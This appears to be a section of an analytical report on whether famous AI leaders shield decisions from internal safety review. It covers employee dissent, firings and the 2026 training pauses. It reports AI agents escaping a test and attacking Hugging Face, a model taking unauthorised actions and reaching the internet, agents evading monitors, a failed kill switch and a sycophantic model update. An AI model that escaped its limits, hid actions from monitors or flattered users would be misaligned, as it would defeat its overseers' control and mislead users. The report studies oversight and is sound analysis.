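OpenAI consulted its advisory council on well-being and AI about the plan in January 2026, three months after the announcement. The members, who include experts in psychology and neuroscience, unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to people who had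 died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. Its system for estimating users' ages was also reportedly mistaking many minors for adults.

Altman pre-empted the council's review, and OpenAI then appeared ready to overrule the council. The council's role was advisory, so the company broke no rule in either case.

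A public promise can protect a decision even if nobody fears the leader or trusts him unduly. The board in the earlier illustration overruled a leader when the expected harm, *p · H*, exceeded the expected loss from offending him, *q · L*. Once he has announced the product, the company also has to pay for going back on its word. Call that cost *R*. The board then overrules him only when

p · H > q · L + R

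With *H* at 100, that board blocked a hired manager's release if the chance of serious harm was above 2%. If almost nobody notices the manager's announcement, *R* might be 1 and the threshold 3%. If the whole world reads it, *R* might be 10 and the threshold 12%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how fame can protect a decision simply because more people hear about it.

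A large audience also includes critics, and if enough of them object to a promise, breaking it can bring little backlash or even be welcomed. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT drew criticism that a quiet change to the model's rules would have avoided. Within a day, the investor Mark Cuban called the plan reckless and predicted that parents would abandon ChatGPT as soon as they thought their children could get at the erotica (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

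OpenAI missed the promised December launch, and the feature was still unavailable in March 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the delay followed resistance from the advisers and that OpenAI was still considering a later launch. The faulty age checks would have been a good reason to wait even without the advisers' objections, so it is hard to say how much the council achieved. The plan was also narrower than the first headlines suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that it covered only text, which a company spokesperson called smut rather than pornography.

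Ryan Beiermeister, one of the plan's internal critics, had meanwhile left OpenAI. She had led the product policy team, which wrote the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* calls her departure disputed, and OpenAI has said it was unrelated to any issue she raised. Whatever the true reason, the timing would worry a colleague who was thinking of objecting.

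Altman's authority as chief executive explains why OpenAI planned to allow adult content, since anyone in that job could have approved it. It is a weaker explanation for why the company told its advisers in January that it would proceed over their objections. OpenAI may have persisted because it had promised the feature publicly, or because of the business case. Critics saw the plan as a way to raise revenue, and a company that needed the money might have ignored its advisers even if it had announced nothing. Comparing internal documents that made the case for the feature before and after the October 14 announcement would help distinguish between these explanations.

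### Brin's memo at Google

Sergey Brin is a better test in principle, because he had no executive post at Google and so no authority to tell an engineer to remove a filter. In February 2025 he sent staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, a memo that soon leaked to the press. In it, he complained that Google's products had too many filters and evasions, told staff to stop building "nanny products", and urged them to trust users more.

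No public record ties a particular change in Gemini's limits to Brin's memo. If the memo had led Google to loosen them soon afterwards, his standing as a founder would be the natural explanation. But Google also had commercial reasons to reduce needless refusals, since rivals were doing the same and customers dislike a chatbot that won't answer. Some engineers had presumably been making the same complaint for months. A record of an employee citing Brin when asking to remove a filter would be good evidence of his influence, especially if the same request had failed before he wrote the memo. Without such a record, the memo shows only that a founder was willing to press his opinion on product limits he had no formal authority to decide.

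Brin wanted Google to trust its users, Altman wanted to treat adults as adults, and Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly objected to censorship. They may well be right about many individual limits. Safety reviewers get blamed for harmful answers but almost never for useless refusals, so they would probably restrict too much if left to themselves. Somebody has to speak for the users who lose out, and a leader is well placed to do it. The problem arises when the leader who argues for loosening a limit also decides whether to loosen it.

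### GPT-4o

The last case centres on users rather than a leader. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and many people had grown fond of its warm, chatty manner. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Users protested at once, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, Altman restored the model for paying customers and conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

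OpenAI already knew that this popularity had a downside. In April 2025 it had released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything they said, and withdrew it a few days later. By the company's own account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it. No founder's name appears in that account, which suggests that a company can overrule a review for the sake of popularity without deferring to a figurehead.

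Users' attachment to GPT-4o, rather than anyone's formal power, brought it back in August, much as staff loyalty had brought back Altman in November 2023. Money mattered on both occasions, and in August the protesters included subscribers who could cancel. It is less certain that their protest overturned a safety decision. OpenAI presented the removal mainly as a simplification, replacing a confusing list of models with one new system. If the company also wanted to move vulnerable users to a less flattering model, it did not make that its main reason, so customers were arguing about taste and convenience.

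When Altman restored GPT-4o, he promised plenty of notice before any retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision. By then the model had far fewer admirers, and most users had had six months to get used to its successors.

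## What employees report about raising concerns

Employees who call a release unsafe may risk their jobs, shares and friendships at work, and some presumably stay silent. Company documents rarely record unspoken objections, so only the employees can describe them. They have done so in interviews, open letters, resignation posts and disputes over dismissals.

### Surveys and interviews

No sound survey shows how many AI company employees trust the internal channels for raising concerns. The closest is an online questionnaire that AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI whistleblowers, developed with Coventry University. Anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can answer. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and where people can take them. In June 2026, AIWI promised a report on the survey's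 page but gave no results or response rate there.

Every survey question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects respondents but makes it hard to check who they are. AIWI plans to catch impostors by asking questions that only an insider could answer and by monitoring metadata on how people complete the form. But on the same page, AIWI promises that the survey collects no metadata. A cautious employee might notice the contradiction and abandon the survey.

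A survey could mislead even if it drew many replies. Suppose that 15,000 people work at these companies and 20% of them distrust their internal channels. If 4% of the distrustful employees answer and 1% of the others do, each group sends 120 replies, and the measured rate of distrust is 50%. If the distrustful employees are afraid of the survey and only 0.5% of them answer, they send 15 of the 135 replies, and the measured rate falls to 11%.

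A survey would also need questions designed to detect the effect of a leader's standing, such as whether people would object as readily to a plan from the chief executive as to the same plan from a middle manager. None of AIWI's listed topics covers that.

*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few quotations can't show how common such views are, but a written policy can't easily prevent subtle retaliation. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and has had an anonymous telephone line for concerns since April 2024, but an employee who is left out of the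 next interesting project would struggle to prove that anyone had retaliated.

Employees may hold back concerns even when no one has threatened them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a model's release, or a rise in the company's value, can reward the whole staff. Someone who tells a reviewer about a skipped test may therefore cost colleagues money. Employees may also fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests remedies including credibly anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may tell reviewers.

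### The complaints of 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over an alleged leak. Four of the eight, including Leike, appear not to have signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return, although Leike called on the board to resign. OpenAI may therefore have lost some of the employees least inclined to defer to Altman.

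Another of the four, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it later. Under exit agreements that Vox revealed that month, departing employees who refused to promise not to disparage OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal, and senators asked Altman about them, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. The agreements also make it harder to interpret former employees' silence in those years, since those who said nothing may have been content or may have promised not to criticise the company.

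In June 2024, a group of mostly current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). The signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

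The next month, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns about the timetable. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

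### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw messages from the exchange and described them in an investigation that DT Next reprinted.

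OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve its security faster. The Times has an interest in the matter because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though the messages support the newspaper's account.

More monitoring might have helped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. By then the company knew what the attack had looked like, so the replay may overstate how well the monitors would have worked in July.

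Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman, the company's most famous figure, was not closely involved. The Times doesn't name the executives who answered the emails. Employees might have hesitated to challenge Brockman because he is a co-founder, but Stuckey is a hired manager whom few people outside the industry have heard of. The executives gave the release schedule as their reason, which any manager with a deadline could have done. Altman may still have had an indirect influence if he set the schedule or the priorities behind it.

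Outsiders with nothing to fear from OpenAI also had trouble getting its attention. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Their experience suggests that the company responded poorly to bad news even when people spoke freely.

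David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and blamed the company's pace. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Robinson's proposed safeguards would protect against a famous leader's mistakes as well as a technician's, but the passages Constantin quotes don't blame any specific leader.

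### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had led a paper on the value of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and had recently pressed OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make that reasoning harder to see. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so safety work can keep up.

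The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, The Information published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired for its investigation. A week later, all three were called to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and lost their jobs.

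The reasons they say they heard were different:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt about his proposal, and removed company secrets before sharing it |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her old access, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it |

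All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI says that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In its full statement, published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI mentions a breach of trust beyond what the three described. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not said publicly what they did. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved app but that using it was not the only reason. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

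OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons. It had also tolerated much criticism. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But even if the three broke a rule, OpenAI could have treated them more harshly because they were critics. Finding out would require knowing how OpenAI treated less outspoken employees who used Signal with outsiders. In 2024, OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He too disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

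None of these accounts says Altman ordered the dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. If the firings frighten the remaining staff, it is because an employer can dismiss people, whether or not its chief executive is famous.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but anyone that frightened would be unlikely to confirm it. The firings could have this effect even if they were justified, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. The researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, asking OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside organisations. The published reply came from the company's research leaders, who agreed with the letter's recommendations.

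On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a description OpenAI disputes. They also complained that the company's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring, according to Constantin.

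Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors OpenAI took on in November, can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. An employee who told Apollo about an ignored warning would therefore need documents or OpenAI's cooperation to get the details into the report. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

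### Leaving and staying at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly," as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

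Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down. He objected more to the race between companies than to any decision by Dario Amodei.

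Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, he said Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human aims and wasn't on track to get one. Hubinger stayed in his job while making these criticisms.

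This is weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent better than OpenAI. Hubinger's warning was close to his own chief executive's view. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. In Hollander's terms, a senior employee who repeats a belief the group already holds uses up little credit. Balesni also publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone above 10% while he worked at OpenAI, which denies that his opinions had anything to do with his dismissal. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly oppose a particular decision by Amodei or Altman and stay.

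Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft federal bill. Wiblin argues that the bill would have made it extremely hard for anyone to stop a developer's dangerous training run, and that the secrecy made it very hard for insiders to object. Employees who hadn't heard of the draft couldn't have challenged it, even if they were free to speak. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the trouble to communication.

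### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers.

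Signing such a letter is safer than objecting alone, partly because the signers share the risk. Suppose a company is prepared to fire at most three critics. A lone objector is certain to be one of them, while someone who signs with 29 colleagues has a 10% chance of being fired, and someone who signs with 999 has a 0.3% chance.

A large group can also do more damage by leaving. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but a company that could replace one unhappy researcher might not survive losing a whole team. The essay acknowledges that leaders control the budgets and that perhaps no single employee can stop a release.

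Leaders also signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Their names presumably reassured junior colleagues, and so their standing helped the case for caution. But an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so signing is weak evidence that the person would ever oppose him. Better evidence would be how many people signed before the leaders did, and whether staff were less willing to sign at companies whose chief executive hadn't.

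The letter was also easy to support because it didn't accuse anyone's manager or reveal a company's secrets. A narrower demand would have been easier to enforce, but organising support for it would have been harder. For example, the two OpenAI employees who wanted better monitoring could hardly have asked a thousand people at other companies to sign a letter about it without disclosing how OpenAI tested its models.

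Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing in September, after Coxon resigned. The letter, his resignation and the attack on Hugging Face may all have contributed, and they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

### Who speaks and who doesn't

Most people who have made specific complaints under their own names have left the company they criticise. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers and found that only one still worked for the company where they had raised concerns. Three had founded organisations active in AI accountability. Another had been legally vindicated but couldn't find work, which might discourage employees who are already hesitant to speak up.

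Employees who leave are freer to talk and were probably unhappier to begin with. Some later work for a competitor or a group that campaigns on AI risk, so they may benefit if others share their view. Those who stay may be silent because they are satisfied with how the company handles concerns, are waiting for their shares to vest, or think they can do more good from inside, so their silence can't be counted as approval or as fear.

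Some anonymous accounts come from people who still have their jobs. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised safety concerns through journalists. Readers have to rely on the journalist to judge the source's motives, and journalists are more likely to publish a complaint than a report that all is well.

The employees described here mostly blame deadlines, competition, secrecy and the fear of losing their jobs. None says they kept quiet because they trusted a famous leader. But employees' reports would probably miss such people, because someone who trusts the leader's assurance that a model is safe may never form a concern to report.

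The public record also tends to omit objections that succeed. Mira Murati's question to OpenAI's general counsel helped get GPT-4 Turbo reviewed in 2023, but the public did not hear about it at the time.

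## Decisions to pause or withhold models in 2026

When an employee's objection succeeds, a company may stop training a model or withhold it from the public, and outsiders sometimes learn of the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such decisions in 2026, most of them after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents had carried it out, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

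### What the companies stopped

Some decisions in the table concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Others concern reinforcement learning, a later stage that improves the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | Who is named as deciding | How long it lasted | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
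| February | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear, but it predates the Hugging Face incident | Anthropic | Until June, by Amodei's account | They could see that there was no general release, but not when the model was ready |
| Summer | Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Anthropic | Several weeks | No |
| August 7 | Parts of the development and release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tests that could not rule out critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Until the limited release on September 3 | Only the release date |
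| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and early findings on Astra | OpenAI | Two weeks, and until August 28 for one large run | No |
| By mid-September | Launch of a Meta Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Unclear | No |
| September 20 | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | No |
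| September 28 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | OpenAI | Open-ended | They could see that the model did not come out |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | No |
| By November 30 | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Safeguards against misuse still needed work | Anthropic | Open-ended | They could see which models came out |

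The companies, rather than individual leaders, took responsibility for these decisions. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly explained the August pause, and Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in November. This doesn't show that they made the decisions, and the announcements leave out who first proposed a pause and who argued against it.

Mythos Preview is the only case that clearly began before the Hugging Face incident. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer on Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. Amodei thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but he made this estimate months later and had reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. A company also gives up less with a restricted release than by withholding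 a model altogether, because it can still serve selected customers.

OpenAI said on August 7 that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI disclosed its wider training pause on August 18, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if a model's capabilities outpaced progress on safety and alignment.

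Anthropic seemed to be taking a different position. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). In one of the incidents behind that pause, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The dates suggest that the pause had already begun by August 14. The two statements are consistent, because a company can pause some training without thinking that its most capable models require it. But people following the news in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI was pausing anything.

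Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria let a reviewer point to an unmet condition instead of having to persuade a manager that more time would be useful.

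### What happened from September to December

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1.

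The public learned this on October 23, three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just published weaknesses they found during an earlier pilot review. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

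OpenAI made a separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout over safety concerns its researchers had raised, and that it said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Of the cases in the table, this one looks most like an internal review that worked. The researchers evidently had the information and were willing to object, and someone with authority agreed with them. It is unclear whether that person could have overruled them. If the review depends on the chief executive's agreement, it cannot stop a release he supports.

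Anthropic said in its prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei announced this latest delay on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and said pretraining had moved from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by then.

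Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic's six-week training delay. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that he also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

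Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It still believes there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before the listing. Anthropic could not have sold the delayed model for some time, and it kept releasing models that it could sell. By the end of the month, it had also stopped the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei described the setbacks to its internal and commercial launches as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

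### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei had argued publicly for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

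People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks one would have achieved little then. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, and he argues that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a slowdown depends on what researchers do with the time, which is harder for outsiders to check than a date.

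He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which can help verify a slowdown but doesn't itself slow development.

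Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. On September 13 he added that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He also told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year. But his finance chief had already told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, so it isn't clear how much he gave up by waiting.

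Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." He had a commercial tie to Amodei, since Anthropic was by then a major customer of his data centres. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding releases would not address much of what worried Amodei, because models that help to build their successors do so inside the company before any release.

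Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. He connected it to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make the essay's proposal "more than just talk". He also warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI, which is a fair concern about any plan for the leading companies to agree on limits.

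Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can judge its own models and delay them when necessary. This works only if the person making the decision is willing to delay, and nobody at Meta can overrule Zuckerberg if he is unwilling.

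Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train these models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if a company's experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. Huang would lose sales if developers trained fewer models, but his position on unsafe companies is stricter than Amodei's. However, someone has to establish that a company is unsafe before shutting it down, and in July even OpenAI learned late what its agents were doing.

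### What a famous leader could add

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The idea was not new to any of them. In July, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed it, said he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Noahpinion. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused those pauses.

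Amodei added a specific promise that his rivals could match in public. A safety committee can stop its own company's model, but it can't offer a competitor anything in return for pausing too. A company that is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead by pausing alone for six weeks, but none if the rival also paused for six weeks. A chief executive can announce what his company will do and challenge a rival to do the same, and a well-known one can expect an answer within hours. Altman gave such an answer when he promised to admit evaluators.

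Amodei believes hiring works in a similar way. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. If he is right, a leader's reputation for caution can change what a rival does without any agreement between them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of how much the practice matters.

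A famous leader's decision also attracts critics who would have ignored the same decision from a committee. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. The venture investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. At least outside the company, Amodei's prominence did not shield the decision from criticism. It is unknown whether Anthropic's own staff felt as free to say that six weeks was too short or too long.

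### Which words became rules

OpenAI made the clearest new rule in August, before Amodei's essay. Its automated monitors must now alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or test. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run at once, according to Fortune (2026). The run therefore continues only if someone shows that the worry is mistaken, whereas under an ordinary advisory process a worried employee has to convince someone senior to stop it.

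The rule gives staff authority they may have lacked before the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI wrote it and can change it. Its value also depends on who may restart a run and whether the technical controls for stopping one work. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson, the safety employee who resigned in the autumn, has described a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

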